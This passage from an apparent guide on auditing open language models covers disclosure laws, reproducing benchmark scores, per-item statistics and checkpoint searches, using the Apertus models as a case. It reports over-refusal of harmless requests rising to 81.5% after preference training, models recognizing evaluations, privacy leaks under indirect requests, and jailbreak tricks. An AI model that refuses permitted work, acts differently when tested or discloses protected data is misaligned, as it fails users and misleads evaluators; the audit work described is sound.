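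The risk is greater if the person who uploaded the files doesn't own them, or if the auditor wants to redistribute them. Apache 2.0 and MIT require an auditor who redistributes files to include notices that may be missing from the download. An auditor should save a dated copy of the licence page and any use policy, check for a licence file, and ask the developer to add one if it is missing. Checking the licences of upstream datasets takes longer and is often impossible. Researchers found searchable listings of training datasets for only 7.1% of the 1.9 million models on Hugging Face.

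### What the law makes developers disclose

Licences govern what an auditor can do with published material, while disclosure laws can require developers to publish some information. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which include large language models, to publish a summary of their training content. This requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of models released before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

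Open-source developers must publish the training summary too, since the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that it is compulsory for all providers of general-purpose models. The Act does exempt them from keeping technical documentation for regulators and from giving information to companies that build the model into their products. To qualify, developers must license the model so that people can access, use, modify and distribute it, and must publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. Models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk do not qualify. The exemption makes little difference to public auditors, because the Act doesn't require companies to publish either set of documents.

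The Commission's template for the summary is six pages long. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains that the template asks about public and private datasets, web scraping, user data and synthetic data, and how the provider handled copyright opt-outs and illegal content. The Act's preamble describes the summary as "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", and the template follows that approach. Completed summaries give data sizes in broad bands, according to *EU AI Act*, a website that compiles them. The middle band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Providers that scrape the web generally must list only the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken.

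Compliance was slow at first. Blankvoort and colleagues found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none of them from the largest providers. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. That month the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* that the summaries were very difficult to find. OpenAI's, for example, was on a general help page. The lab has since found 80. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* also reports that the EU's AI Office is investigating compliance and that providers risk fines.

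The AI Accountability Lab's grades measure how well a provider completed the form, not how much an auditor can learn from the release. *Apertus v1.5* (2026) gives the Apertus summary a C for transparency and a C+ for usefulness. The section on public datasets received full marks, but the developers stated in the summary that they had used crawlers and gave no details about them. Yet the Apertus team's public list of datasets goes far beyond what the form requires. A closed developer could get a better grade while keeping all its training documents private.

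California's Training Data Transparency Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training datasets, including the sources or owners, the types of data, whether the data include copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected them. It has no general exemption for open-source models. According to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic described their data broadly in their first filings and left out details of specific datasets.

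Neither law gives an auditor the training data, and a summary can't show whether a benchmark question was in it, how often a document appeared, or at which stage the model learned from that document. A summary may also not distinguish between versions of a model. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) applies the same description of the types and quantities of data to that model and "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". If a later release behaves differently, an auditor can't tell from the summary whether the data changed.

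The summaries are still useful because they make specific public claims that auditors can test. If a developer declares that it used no customer conversations, for example, later evidence could contradict it. An auditor can already compare much of the Apertus summary with the list of datasets and the datasets themselves, but checking the summary for GPT-6 Astra would require records that only OpenAI holds.

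## Evaluation suites: repeating and challenging the developer's tests

An auditor who has the developer's evaluation suite can repeat a run to check the published score, or change the test to find out whether the score measures what the developer claims. Both require knowing the steps between a question and a score.

### One test run, step by step

If 3 pencils cost 2 francs, how much do 12 pencils cost? This invented question is in the style of GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems. The evaluation harness handles the question in seven steps.

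1. It reads the item, meaning the question and the reference answer (8), from a data file.
2. It puts the question into a prompt template, a fixed wording that might ask the model to finish with "The answer is".
3. It may add worked examples, which are solved problems that show the expected format.
4. It sends the prompt to the model with decoding settings, which control how much randomness goes into the choice of each token and how long the reply can get.
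5. It extracts the answer, for example by looking for the number after "The answer is".
6. It scores the answer against the reference. For open-ended questions, another language model often acts as the judge.
7. It averages the scores over all the items.

In some multiple-choice tests, the harness computes the probability the model assigns to each option and counts the most probable one as the model's answer, without having the model write anything.

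Two people can make different choices at almost any of these steps without either making a mistake. The Apertus 1.5 report, for example, sometimes gives the same model two scores on one benchmark. When Xu and colleagues compare the finished 8B model with other models, they report a score of 68.8 on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. In the table showing the model's progress through post-training, the score is 85.5. For the first score, a task counts as solved only if a single attempt works. The report's list of settings allows ten attempts, which probably explains the second. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the model scores 7.5 averaged over eight runs, but 13.3 (4 of 30) in what looks like a single run. An auditor who compared a score from one table with a run under the other table's settings would report a discrepancy caused only by the settings.

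Prompt wording can matter even more. According to the literature review in Bronder's *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), Sclar and colleagues found in 2024 that equivalent prompt formats could produce accuracies up to 76 points apart.

Answer extraction is easy to overlook because it happens after the model has finished. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, changed only the extraction rule for one small model, and its GSM8K score rose from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same replies. On the pencil question, a strict rule that requires the words "The answer is" would reject a reply that ends "so they cost 8 francs". A tolerant rule that takes the last number in the reply would accept it, but would also read "8 francs for 12 pencils" as 12 and mark it wrong.

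### EuroVLM's two scores on AI2D

AI2D is a set of multiple-choice questions about school science diagrams. In their comparison of models that can read images, Xu and colleagues report a score of 15.8% for EuroVLM 9B and 74.3% for Apertus 1.5 8B. The prompt asks for the letter of the right option, and the harness gives credit only for a bare letter. EuroVLM answered in prose 74.6% of the time, while every other model almost always followed the format. When the team rescored the same replies with an extractor that accepts prose, EuroVLM got 64.3%.

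The lower score was already some evidence of this. If EuroVLM gave a bare letter in the remaining 25.4% of its replies, and 15.8% of all replies earned credit, it was right in about 62% of the replies the harness could read.

The score an auditor should use depends on the claim. The 15.8% score is a fair measure of how well the model would do if it had to pass its answer to a program that accepts only a letter, but it is badly misleading as a measure of whether the model understands diagrams. With the tolerant score, Apertus's lead falls from 58.5 points to 10. Xu and colleagues print the lower figure in the table and explain it in a note, which could easily get lost when someone copies the table. They were able to correct the score without rerunning the model because they still had its replies.

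### What harnesses standardize

A shared harness saves auditors from reconstructing these choices from a paper's description. In EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, each benchmark has a configuration file that sets the template, the number of worked examples, the extraction rule and the scoring method. To compare checkpoints fairly, the Apertus team added a layer to their own version that also keeps the model's serving setup constant.

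Ai2 has built several tools of this kind. *OLMES* (2024) proposed a standard set of evaluation choices after finding that papers and leaderboards gave different scores for the same models on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. The accompanying software, the *Open Language Model Evaluation System (OLMES)*, builds on lm-evaluation-harness and records more detail about each reply. *olmo-eval* (2026) is a newer tool for developers who repeatedly run the same tests on a changing model. The tool's documentation describes separate components for the benchmark, the prompt format, running the model, scoring each reply and calculating the final average. This should also suit auditors, because they can replace one component, such as the scorer, without changing the others.

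Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, is popular for agent tests, in which a model completes a task in many steps, often with tools. Bronder used it for a study of honesty in a text-adventure game. Each log records which revision of the code produced it and whether the code had unsaved changes at the time. Bronder disclosed that the code had unsaved changes during one set of runs.

A benchmark's name is not enough to repeat a score, even with standard software. *SafetyRepro* (2026) tested three models of 7 to 9 billion weights on several packages' versions of two benchmarks. Scores differed by up to 21.7 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and 22.7 on BBQ, which tests for social bias. The packages were measuring different things under the same name. An auditor therefore needs the developer's harness, including its version and any local changes.

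Agent tests also depend on the computer environment the agent works in. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi, 2026), a small pilot study, found that none of eight well-known agent benchmark papers fully identified a packaged copy of that environment. Without that copy, an auditor can't tell whether a task failed because of the model or a different software version.

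### Repeating a published score

The easiest check is to score the developer's saved replies again. *SlopBench* (2026), which ranks models by how repetitive their writing is, published its outputs and its scoring program, and running the program on those outputs reproduces every automatic score exactly. Its creators also used the outputs to examine the effect of 232 missing replies, 1.15% of the total. When they used only the scenarios that all eighteen models had completed, the top and bottom of the ranking stayed the same and seven models in the middle moved. But nobody can regenerate the original run exactly, because the creators did not keep a full record of the settings and software.

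Rerunning the model tests more of the process, but the auditor should expect some difference in the scores. *dQwen3.5* (2026) checked its own harness against 18 scores that other developers had published for their models. The median difference was about two points. Scores on two code tests differed by about 13 points, including HumanEval, where Dream-7B scored 44.5 instead of the published 57.9. The original developers' scripts generated or processed the code differently. *Rollout Cards* (2026) lists a larger gap of 14.9 points between two MMLU scores for LLaMA-65B with identical weights. An auditor who finds a gap this large should rule out differences in the set-up before suspecting that the developer misreported the result.

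Saved replies make that search much quicker. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) provides a common format for evaluation records and uses it to compare official results from HELM, a large public evaluation project, with its own runs of three models on fourteen benchmarks. In one comparison, the two runs had no test items in common. In another, the official replies from Pythia were empty and scored zero, while the new run produced text that earned low scores. An average would have hidden both problems. The records were not always enough to explain a difference, particularly when they lacked details of how the model was served.

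Language-model judges add another source of variation. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) ran LiveMCPBench, an agent test with 95 tasks, 23 times in the same configuration and got scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. The agent took different routes each time, and the judge also wrote new marking criteria for every run. *CARE-MH* (2026), a study of mental-health benchmarks, had to replace judge models that their providers had retired, and the scores for the same replies changed.

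Xu and colleagues mostly use judges with public weights, which an auditor can store and run later. But for some chat benchmarks in the post-training tables they use OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3-mini, and nobody will be able to reproduce those scores once OpenAI withdraws the models. A different judge can still give similar results, and on their hallucination test, switching to a second judge changed the rates by at most two points.

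The Apertus team also check their harness before relying on it by trying to reproduce the published scores of other open models. They leave out any benchmark whose scores they can't reproduce. This is sensible, but an auditor may want to see the list of rejected benchmarks, because a developer could drop a benchmark for giving an unwelcome result.

### Changing the test

A repeated run that gives the same score confirms only that the developer reported the test correctly. The test may still be a poor measure. An auditor who has the suite can change one feature of the test at a time while keeping the model fixed.

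In Bronder's study, for example, a language model explored a game world and eventually had to declare whether it had finished its quest. Bronder could check the answer against the game engine, so no judge was necessary. In the first version, the model could only declare the quest "complete" or "unreachable", and it gave one of these answers in 38 of 40 games. When Bronder allowed a third answer, "incomplete", the model gave one of the original two in 7 of 40 games in the same worlds. In another comparison, adding a sentence that explained how to win cut false declarations from 18 in 59 games to none in 58.

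An evaluator who ran only the first version might have concluded that the model was prone to false claims, when the test gave it no way to express uncertainty. The study covers one model in one artificial world, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other tests. But an auditor can make the same kind of change to any suite whose prompts and scoring code are public.

### Why per-item outputs matter

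Per-item outputs let an auditor examine the individual replies behind an average. For example, the Apertus team measured how often their models refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The 8B model's refusal rate rose from 3.6% after supervised fine-tuning to 81.5% at the end of training. Some of the prompts deserve a refusal, so Xu and colleagues treat the figures as a trend rather than a rate of mistaken refusals. An auditor with the individual replies could separate the justified refusals from the mistaken ones and calculate that rate.

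Per-item outputs also make comparisons between models much more precise. Suppose model A answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and model B answers 720, and treat the questions as a random sample of all the questions the test could have asked. The standard error, which measures how much a score would typically vary from one such sample to another, is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. For model A this is √(0.70 × 0.30/1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points, and model B's is almost the same. If the models had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference between them would be √(1.45² + 1.42²), or about 2.0 points. The difference itself is 2 points, so it could easily be chance.

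But both models answered the same questions. Suppose they disagree on only 60: A alone is right on 20, and B alone is right on 40. The other 940 questions don't favour either model. The paired standard error depends on the disagreements:

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n

where b and c are the numbers of questions that only one of the models got right. Here it is √(60 − 0.4)/1,000, or about 0.8 points. The 2-point difference is now about 2.6 standard errors, which is fairly strong evidence that B is better on this kind of question.

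An auditor can't do this calculation from the two averages alone. Scores of 70% and 72% could also come from 400 disagreements split 190 to 210, which would give a paired error of about 2.0 points, no better than the unpaired one. Neither formula accounts for wrong reference answers, a faulty extractor or variation between repeated runs.

### An audit of claims that two models are equivalent

Developers often claim that changing a model has made no difference. They commonly say this about compression, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory, and describe the result as "near-lossless". Singh examined such claims by collecting 1,707 public comparisons, each pairing a compressed model with its original on one test. The two scores were the same in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right, with gains on some questions cancelling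 out losses on others. This could matter a great deal if, say, the losses were all in one language.

The paired records also showed that in some comparisons the original and compressed models had answered different sets of questions. Anyone who saw only the leaderboard would have assumed the scores were comparable.

To support a claim of equivalence, a developer should state in advance how large a difference would still count as negligible, and then test enough questions to rule out anything larger. Failing to find a difference isn't enough, because a very small test would rarely find one. Singh calculates the number of questions needed as

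((1.645 + 0.842) × √d/m)²

where d is the share of questions on which the models disagree and m is the acceptable difference. The two constants set a 5% risk of wrongly declaring equivalence and an 80% chance of confirming it if the models really are equally accurate. On MMLU, where a compressed model typically disagrees with the original on 14% of questions, showing equivalence to within 2 points takes 2,164 questions. Showing it to within 1 point takes four times as many.

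In the main audit, published in August 2026, Singh examined 17 claims of equivalence in research papers, model descriptions and vendors' documentation, and found 16 eligible. None of the 16 sources had released per-item outputs for the tasks its claim covered, although three had released them for other tasks. None had stated an acceptable difference in advance.

Of the 11 claims with enough information to assess, 10 rested on enough questions for a 2-point margin. Singh finds that outsiders can't check these claims from what the sources published, but does not say that any of them is false. Sixteen sources are also too few to show how common the problem is. File size is hardly an obstacle to publishing more, since the outputs for a few thousand questions take up only a few megabytes.

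Fully open developers may also leave out per-item outputs. The main list of released repositories in the Apertus 1.5 report includes the evaluation harnesses but no per-item outputs. An auditor can generate new ones from the public weights, which would be enough to check, for instance, the report's statement that an 8-bit version of Apertus is near-lossless. But new outputs are less useful for explaining why a published score differs from the auditor's, because they don't record the developer's original run.

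### Public, private and renewed tests

Publishing a test has two main drawbacks. The first is that the test may contaminate the training data of later models. Contamination doesn't affect a model whose weights were final when the test came out, so the original audit remains valid. But it makes the test less useful for the next model, unless the developer publishes that model's training data and auditors can search it for the questions.

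The second drawback is that a model may recognize the test and behave differently than it does in ordinary use. Bronder cites a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues in which models could tell evaluations from other situations more often than chance. An auditor can reword the questions or place them in ordinary-looking requests to see whether the behaviour changes. Keeping the questions secret helps less here, since a model may recognize the style of a test it has never seen.

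Private tests deal better with the first problem, especially for open-weight models, because an auditor can run the model on their own computer without the questions ever reaching the developer. Testing a closed model usually means sending the questions to the company that made it. However, readers can't check a private test for wrong answers or unfair questions, so they have to trust whoever wrote it.

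Auditors are worse off when only the developer has the test. The Apertus team wrote SwitzerlandQA, a benchmark of knowledge about Switzerland, and used it during development. The 8B model scores 64.6 on it, against 53.4 for Ai2's Olmo 3 7B. Xu and colleagues say they will release the test, but until then outsiders cannot repeat the comparison. The comparison is an exception to their statement that readers can trace every claim in the report to released artifacts.

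The team also set aside six benchmarks that they never looked at when choosing checkpoints. From supervised fine-tuning to the end of training, the 8B model's average rose by 3.5 points on these and by 7.7 points on the development benchmarks. The two groups test different skills, so the gap doesn't prove that the team tuned the model too closely to the development set. The six benchmarks are public, so the model could still have trained on their questions. One of them, GSM8K-Platinum, is a corrected version of a benchmark in the development set.

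Another approach is to write new questions regularly, as AIME does every year. Problems written after a model's release can't have been copied into its training data. But new exams sometimes contain old problems. In one experiment, Xu and colleagues had to drop the first problem of AIME 2026 because it was already in a training set from 2025. Each exam also has only 30 problems, so a score of 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Difficulty varies from year to year too, so a higher score on a later exam may not mean a better model.

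Auditors can keep a test secret and still offer some accountability by publishing its hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, before they run the test. Changing even one character of the file gives a different hash, and nobody can feasibly work out the contents from the hash alone. When the auditors later release the questions, readers can confirm that the auditors didn't change them after seeing the results. If the file is short enough to guess, the auditors should add a long random string before computing the hash. The hash can't show that the questions were good, or that the auditors kept them secret in the meantime.

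Singh had no right to republish the full text of some of the documents in the audit, so he published their addresses and hashes with a program for downloading them. Anyone who downloads a document can use the hash to check that it is the version he read.

### The safety criteria Apertus withholds

The Apertus team used public benchmarks for part of their safety testing, so an auditor can repeat that part. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the 8B model complied with 1.3% of direct requests and 31.5% of requests that used human-written tricks to get around refusals. But Xu and colleagues argue that benchmarks are not enough to decide whether a model is safe to release, because a single likely and severe risk could be reason to withhold it.

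They therefore also tested every release candidate by hand for dangers including help with weapons, cyberattacks and child sexual abuse. Anyone can remove an open-weight model's refusals with further training, so for the most dangerous uses the team also disabled refusal in copies of the model and tested what those copies could do. They gave early access to outside evaluators, including Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland for cyberattacks and the federal government's Spiez Laboratory for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

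The team have published the scenarios they considered and summaries of the results, but not the criteria for judging the answers, which they say could themselves help malicious users. Judging whether a reply would be useful to an attacker requires knowing what a workable answer looks like, and a marking guide with that information could help an attacker find the mistakes in a model's instructions. The full review report is available on request.

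This seems a reasonable exception to full openness, but it limits what an auditor can confirm. According to the summary, for example, the weapons recipes they examined lacked enough information for someone to assemble a weapon at home, but an outsider can't repeat that judgement without the criteria. The developer also decides who gets the report. If the developer published a hash of the criteria and the report at release, anyone who later received them could at least check that they were the originals.

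Auditors can still design their own tests, using the published summary to decide where to start. The team tested the models in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian, and found that in Serbian they refused fewer weapons requests and didn't consistently warn users about harmful health advice. An auditor could test the health advice with ordinary questions in Serbian and other less common languages, and could publish every prompt and reply without giving attackers anything useful.

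## Checkpoints: finding when a behaviour appeared

Testing a finished model can show that it refuses harmless requests, but not which part of training caused this. An auditor who has checkpoints can run the same test on earlier versions of the model and narrow down when the behaviour appeared, which leaves far fewer possible causes to investigate.

### What a checkpoint contains

Every checkpoint contains the model's weights, and some also contain the optimizer state, which is much larger. Xu and colleagues report that a checkpoint of Apertus 1.5 70B takes up about 1.2 TB with the optimizer state and 132 GB without it. They therefore keep the optimizer state only at the boundaries between training phases and delete it from the checkpoints in between.

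Dividing by 70 billion weights gives about 17 bytes per weight for the full checkpoint and 1.9 for the smaller one. The smaller figure is close to the two bytes needed to store a weight as a 16-bit number. The larger figure is close to what we would expect if the checkpoint also includes the data used to update the weights. AdEMAMix, the optimizer that trained Apertus, keeps three running averages for each weight: a fast and a slow average of the adjustments that recent batches of data suggest, and an average of their squares. At four bytes each, these add 12 bytes. Training programs usually also keep a more precise four-byte copy of the weight. With the two-byte weight, the total is 18 bytes per weight, or 1.26 TB.

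Without the averages, a restarted run adjusts the weights differently from the original run, even on the same data. How much this matters depends on the audit.

| What the auditor wants to do | What the checkpoint must contain |
|---|---|
| Test the model's behaviour or study its activations | Weights |
| Fork the run, meaning continue training from this point with different data or settings | Weights; the optimizer state reduces the disturbance at the start |
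| Resume the run exactly | Weights, optimizer state, position in the data and in the schedule of settings, state of the random-number generator |

Resuming a training run exactly from a checkpoint also requires the original data and code. An auditor can use this to check the developer's account of the run, which is a separate kind of audit from finding when a behaviour appeared.

The missing optimizer state doesn't matter at points where the developer also discarded it. The Apertus team began the 1.5 training with fresh optimizer states because the new image and audio tokens had none. They reset the states again at each of the four steps that lengthened the text the models can handle. An auditor who has the weights from the start of one of those steps can begin exactly as the team did. A reset does more damage in the middle of a phase. When the team moved the 70B run to more machines, they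 reorganized the optimizer states by hand to avoid a reset.

### Searching for the change

The search has four steps:

1. Run one test, with the same prompts and settings, on a series of checkpoints.
2. Find the neighbouring checkpoints between which the result changes.
3. List the data the model saw between them and any settings that changed.
4. Test the suspected cause by branching. Train two copies from the earlier checkpoint, one as the developer did and one without the suspected cause, and compare them.

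The Apertus team use a version of the first two steps themselves. When the model's behaviour gets worse, they compare the models from every post-training stage on the same prompts.

An auditor with many checkpoints can use bisection to avoid testing them all. Suppose a behaviour is absent from the first of 17 checkpoints and present in the last, so it appeared in one of the 16 intervals between them. The auditor tests the ninth checkpoint. If the behaviour is present, it appeared in the first eight intervals, and if not, in the last eight. Each test halves the number of intervals left, so four tests are enough. In general, searching k intervals takes about log₂(k) tests. Olmicro has 1,707 checkpoints for its five models, an average of about 340 per model, and nine tests would be enough to search that many.

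Bisection works only if the behaviour changes once. If it changes several times, bisection finds one change and misses the rest. Apertus 1.5 8B, for example, lost much of its ability to find information in long documents and then regained it. On RULER, a test of this ability, the base model scored 61.5% with inputs of about 128,000 tokens. Its score fell to 18.9% after the main round of supervised fine-tuning, recovered to 59.5% after further fine-tuning on long documents, and ended at 61.1%. An auditor who compared only the base and finished models would see no reason to bisect. It is safer to test a spread of checkpoints first, perhaps one in twenty, and then bisect each interval in which the result changes.

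Unreliable tests are another problem, because one wrong result sends the search into the wrong half. If each of nine tests has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, there is only about a 63% chance that all nine are right. And if a behaviour develops gradually, bisection finds only the point where the score crosses a threshold the auditor chose.

A change in behaviour between checkpoints can come from training settings as well as data. Early in the training of Apertus 1.5, the models got slightly worse at predicting text just as the team introduced images and audio. Xu and colleagues concluded that the main cause was the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, though trial runs suggested that the new data also contributed. Apertus 1.0 had finished training at a low learning rate, and raising it again made the models worse at text until the team lowered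 it at the end of pretraining. A checkpoint from the middle of a run may therefore score worse than the same model would after a short period at a low learning rate.

Errors in converting checkpoint files can also distort test results. The program that converted Apertus checkpoints for testing dropped a setting that affects how the model tracks the positions of tokens. The converted models scored worse than the originals, which accounted for part of an apparent decline. Before looking for a cause in the training data, an auditor should check that every checkpoint in the series went through the same conversion.

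### Where the Apertus refusals came from

The rise in Apertus 1.5's refusals of harmless requests is a good case for this method because the team published a model from each main stage of post-training. The table breaks the rise down by stage, using the hard subset of a test called OR-Bench. Some of the prompts deserve a refusal, so only the trend is meaningful.

| After this stage | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
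| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.6% | 2.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 24.7% |
| Preference training | 79.0% | 67.6% |
| Charter training | 81.5% | Not used |

In the 8B model, preference training accounts for 71.4 of the 77.9 points. The charter stage added only 2.5, though someone who had only read about the training might have suspected it, because its 8,354 prompts were chosen for raising safety and value questions. The judge model's instructions for that stage included the statement that Apertus "should not learn to overrefuse", which may have limited the increase. The model also rarely refused these prompts after supervised fine-tuning, even though the data for that stage included about 16,000 examples of safety refusals.

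The next step is to look at the preference data. For each prompt, the 8B model generated 12 replies and a judge model scored them for helpfulness. Training then favoured the highest-scoring reply over the lowest. About 11% of the prompts came from three safety datasets. The judge may often have given refusals the top score on those prompts, and the model may then have started refusing harmless requests that looked similar. Or the judge may have scored cautious replies higher on all kinds of prompts.

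An auditor could test these explanations by training three branches from the published reinforcement-learning checkpoint. The first would repeat the preference stage as published. The second would replace the safety prompts with ordinary ones, and the third would keep the safety prompts but use a different judge. If refusals rose sharply in the first and third branches but not in the second, the safety prompts would be the likely cause.

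The original 8B stage took less than 12 hours on 24 machines with four GPUs each, which is at most about 1,150 GPU-hours per branch. A university group with supercomputer time could run that. A shorter run might be enough, since the effect is so large.

The 70B model is harder to explain. Reinforcement learning added 21.8 points, a third of the total rise, although the published list of 349,300 prompts for that stage has no safety category. The prompts are mostly mathematics, code, instruction-following and other tasks with checkable answers. An auditor who searched them for safety topics would probably find little that explains the gain. The same stage shortened the model's average reply on chat tests from 367 to 253 tokens. Refusals are usually short, so the two changes may be connected, but testing this would take a branching experiment.

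### One stage can have opposite effects

The result of a search also depends on the test. Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, gave the Apertus 1.5 models invented personal records and told them to disclose each record only to the person it described. When users directly asked the 70B model for someone else's data, it disclosed the data 32% of the time before preference training and 4% of the time after.

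With one kind of indirect request, disclosure instead became more common as training progressed. The 8B model disclosed the data in 71% of cases after supervised fine-tuning, 82% after reinforcement learning and 97% after preference training. In the 70B model, the rate rose from 84% to 96% after reinforcement learning and was still 95% in the released version. An auditor who tried only direct requests would have concluded that preference training had largely solved the problem.

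The study also found a behaviour that was already present at the first stage checkpoint, so the series does not show when it appeared. With its reasoning mode on, the 8B model exposed protected data in 88% of complete replies after supervised fine-tuning, and the rate stayed between 87% and 91% from then on. Most of these leaks may have the same origin, before that first checkpoint. To find it, the auditor would have to test checkpoints saved during supervised fine-tuning, or the base model, which may not follow the format of the test.

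These rates come from a limited set of invented scenarios and are not estimates of how often Apertus leaks data in ordinary use. The comparison between stages is more reliable, because every version got the same requests.

### Memorization across training

Memorization was one of the first things researchers studied with public checkpoints. In 2023, the Pythia team predicted that models would be more likely to memorize text they saw late in training. In their first experiments, the order in which models saw the text made no difference. But according to *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), later studies with better methods confirmed the prediction.

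*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) found the same pattern in Ai2's OLMo-7B. Its test looks for signs of memorization in the probabilities a model assigns to sequences from its training data. The signs were strongest for sequences the model was trained on shortly before the tested checkpoint.

Models can forget text they memorized earlier in training. *Hubble* (2025) inserted chosen passages into the training data and measured memorization every 2,000 steps, up to step 48,000. It focused on passages inserted 256 times. Memorization of these rose as the model encountered the copies, peaked once it had seen them all, and then declined. Models that saw the inserted text only early in training remembered less of it at the end than models that saw it late.

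The effect of test questions in the training data fades in a similar way. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) retrained a small Olmo 2 model on 210 billion tokens, changing 1.8% of the data to run ten experiments. They could compare the result with Ai2's original model because its data and training recipe were public. Test questions that appeared four times in the data raised the new model's score on those questions by about 1 percentage point, while 144 appearances raised it by 19. Much of the contamination's effect had faded by the end of training.

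An auditor who finds a benchmark question in the training data should check when and how often the model saw it, because a question that appeared only a few times early in training may have had almost no effect on the final score.

Because models can forget training text as training continues, an earlier checkpoint may still reproduce a passage that the finished model no longer does. Anyone can download a published checkpoint, so a privacy audit of a full release should cover some earlier checkpoints as well as the finished model.

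Bordt and Pawelczyk also released software for continuing to train Olmo 2 and Olmo 3 models on altered data. They used short runs of this kind from intermediate checkpoints to check whether their ten experiments interfered with one another, and found very little interference. An auditor could use the same software for a branching test.

### How far apart the checkpoints are

A search can't date a change more precisely than the gap between two checkpoints. Ai2 saved the Olmicro models every 1,000 steps, or every 5,000 steps during the final long-document stage for the four smaller models. The gaps in Apertus's post-training matter more, because each one can cover a whole stage. The 8B model's preference stage ran for 948 steps and used about 243,000 prompts. Comparing the main checkpoints before and after it shows that refusals rose during the stage, but not which prompts came just before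 the rise.

If the developer has published the optimizer state, the data order and the code, an auditor can rerun training between two checkpoints and save more ones along the way. Without the optimizer state, the rerun will drift from the original, though it may still show roughly when the behaviour appears.

Storage explains much of the difference between releases. At two bytes per weight, a checkpoint of the largest Olmicro model takes up about 5.4 GB. Saving 340 checkpoints of Apertus 1.5 70B would take about 45 TB without the optimizer states and about 400 TB with them.

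Models change fastest at the beginning of training, so evenly spaced checkpoints aren't always best. Biderman and colleagues describe research in which, early in training, a model's predictions first reflected how common single tokens were, then pairs of tokens, then triples. EleutherAI saved Pythia at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps. An auditor studying safety behaviour will usually need more checkpoints from the end of training, when post-training changes the model quickly with comparatively little data.

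### Telling a real change from chance

Checkpoints from one run can show that Apertus 1.5 8B began refusing harmless requests during preference training. The same preference data might not have this effect on another model, or even on the same model in a second run, because training involves random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. A program generates these choices from a starting number called a seed.

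Training the same model with different random seeds can produce very different scores. In one of the Apertus team's trials, three runs with the same data and settings scored between 27.2 and 39.2 on MGSM, a test of school mathematics in several languages. The models mostly gave a number without showing their working, so the scores reflected how they answered as well as their ability. If an auditor trained one branch with a suspected dataset and one without it, a 10-point difference on this test could easily be chance. Training each branch with several seeds would show how much the scores vary from seed to seed.

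*PolyPythias* (2025) provides the repeated runs needed to study this variation in pretraining. It adds 45 runs to Pythia, for a total of ten seeds at each of five model sizes. Training was largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. This is reassuring for general measures of ability, but doesn't guarantee that an unusual behaviour will appear in every run. Even ten matching runs leave some doubt, because a behaviour with a 74% chance of appearing in each run would appear in all ten about 5% of the time.

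The auditor also has to decide what counts as the same result. Biderman and colleagues cite a study of Pythia checkpoints which found that the overall method models used for a task stayed consistent across training and model sizes, while the individual neurons involved kept changing. So a claim about the method might hold for a second training run even if a claim about a particular neuron did not.

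Nobody is likely to repeat the pretraining of a 70-billion-parameter model ten times for an audit. The main pretraining stages of Apertus 1.5 70B took about 1.5 million GPU-hours, even though they only extended an existing model. Repeated runs are practical for small models, or for short branches that start from a late checkpoint.

### Is the history worth studying?

Biderman and colleagues argue that AI researchers give too little attention to how models develop. When a model misbehaves, developers usually ask how to train the behaviour away and rarely why it appeared. The paper calls this "fix it in post", a film-making phrase for leaving problems to be solved after shooting.

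They argue that such fixes are fragile. Further training on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training, and some models will answer a harmful request if the user puts it in the past tense or in a less common language. They also argue that an explanation of the training process can apply to every model the process produces, while an explanation of one finished model may apply only to that model.

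Studying only the finished model can also mislead researchers about how it works. Researchers once hoped to understand neural networks through neurons that respond to a single category of input. Later work found that these neurons were left over from early training and made the networks perform worse.

Biderman and colleagues want a science of training that can predict a model's properties, then correct problems during a run, and eventually design training to produce the properties developers want. Researchers can already predict a model's average error on text well, but they are worse at predicting which passages a large model will memorize. Partly trained checkpoints predict this better than smaller finished models do, but they are still not reliable enough.

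The most serious objection is that a theory of training could take many years, while companies are releasing models now and training them to refuse dangerous requests already reduces harm. Biderman and colleagues accept that short-term fixes are often necessary, and want research on training to add to them. This seems a fair answer, but they also write that recurring failures such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) are a direct result of fixing problems afterwards. To show that, someone would have to build a comparable model with safety designed in from the start and find that it resists jailbreaks better. They cite only two early methods as steps in that direction.

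The Apertus refusals support part of the argument, because they show that late training can have large side effects. Preference training raised the 8B model's average score across the team's development tests from 49.3% to 54.8%, and it also produced most of the unwanted caution. But because post-training caused the caution, studying pretraining more closely might not have prevented it.

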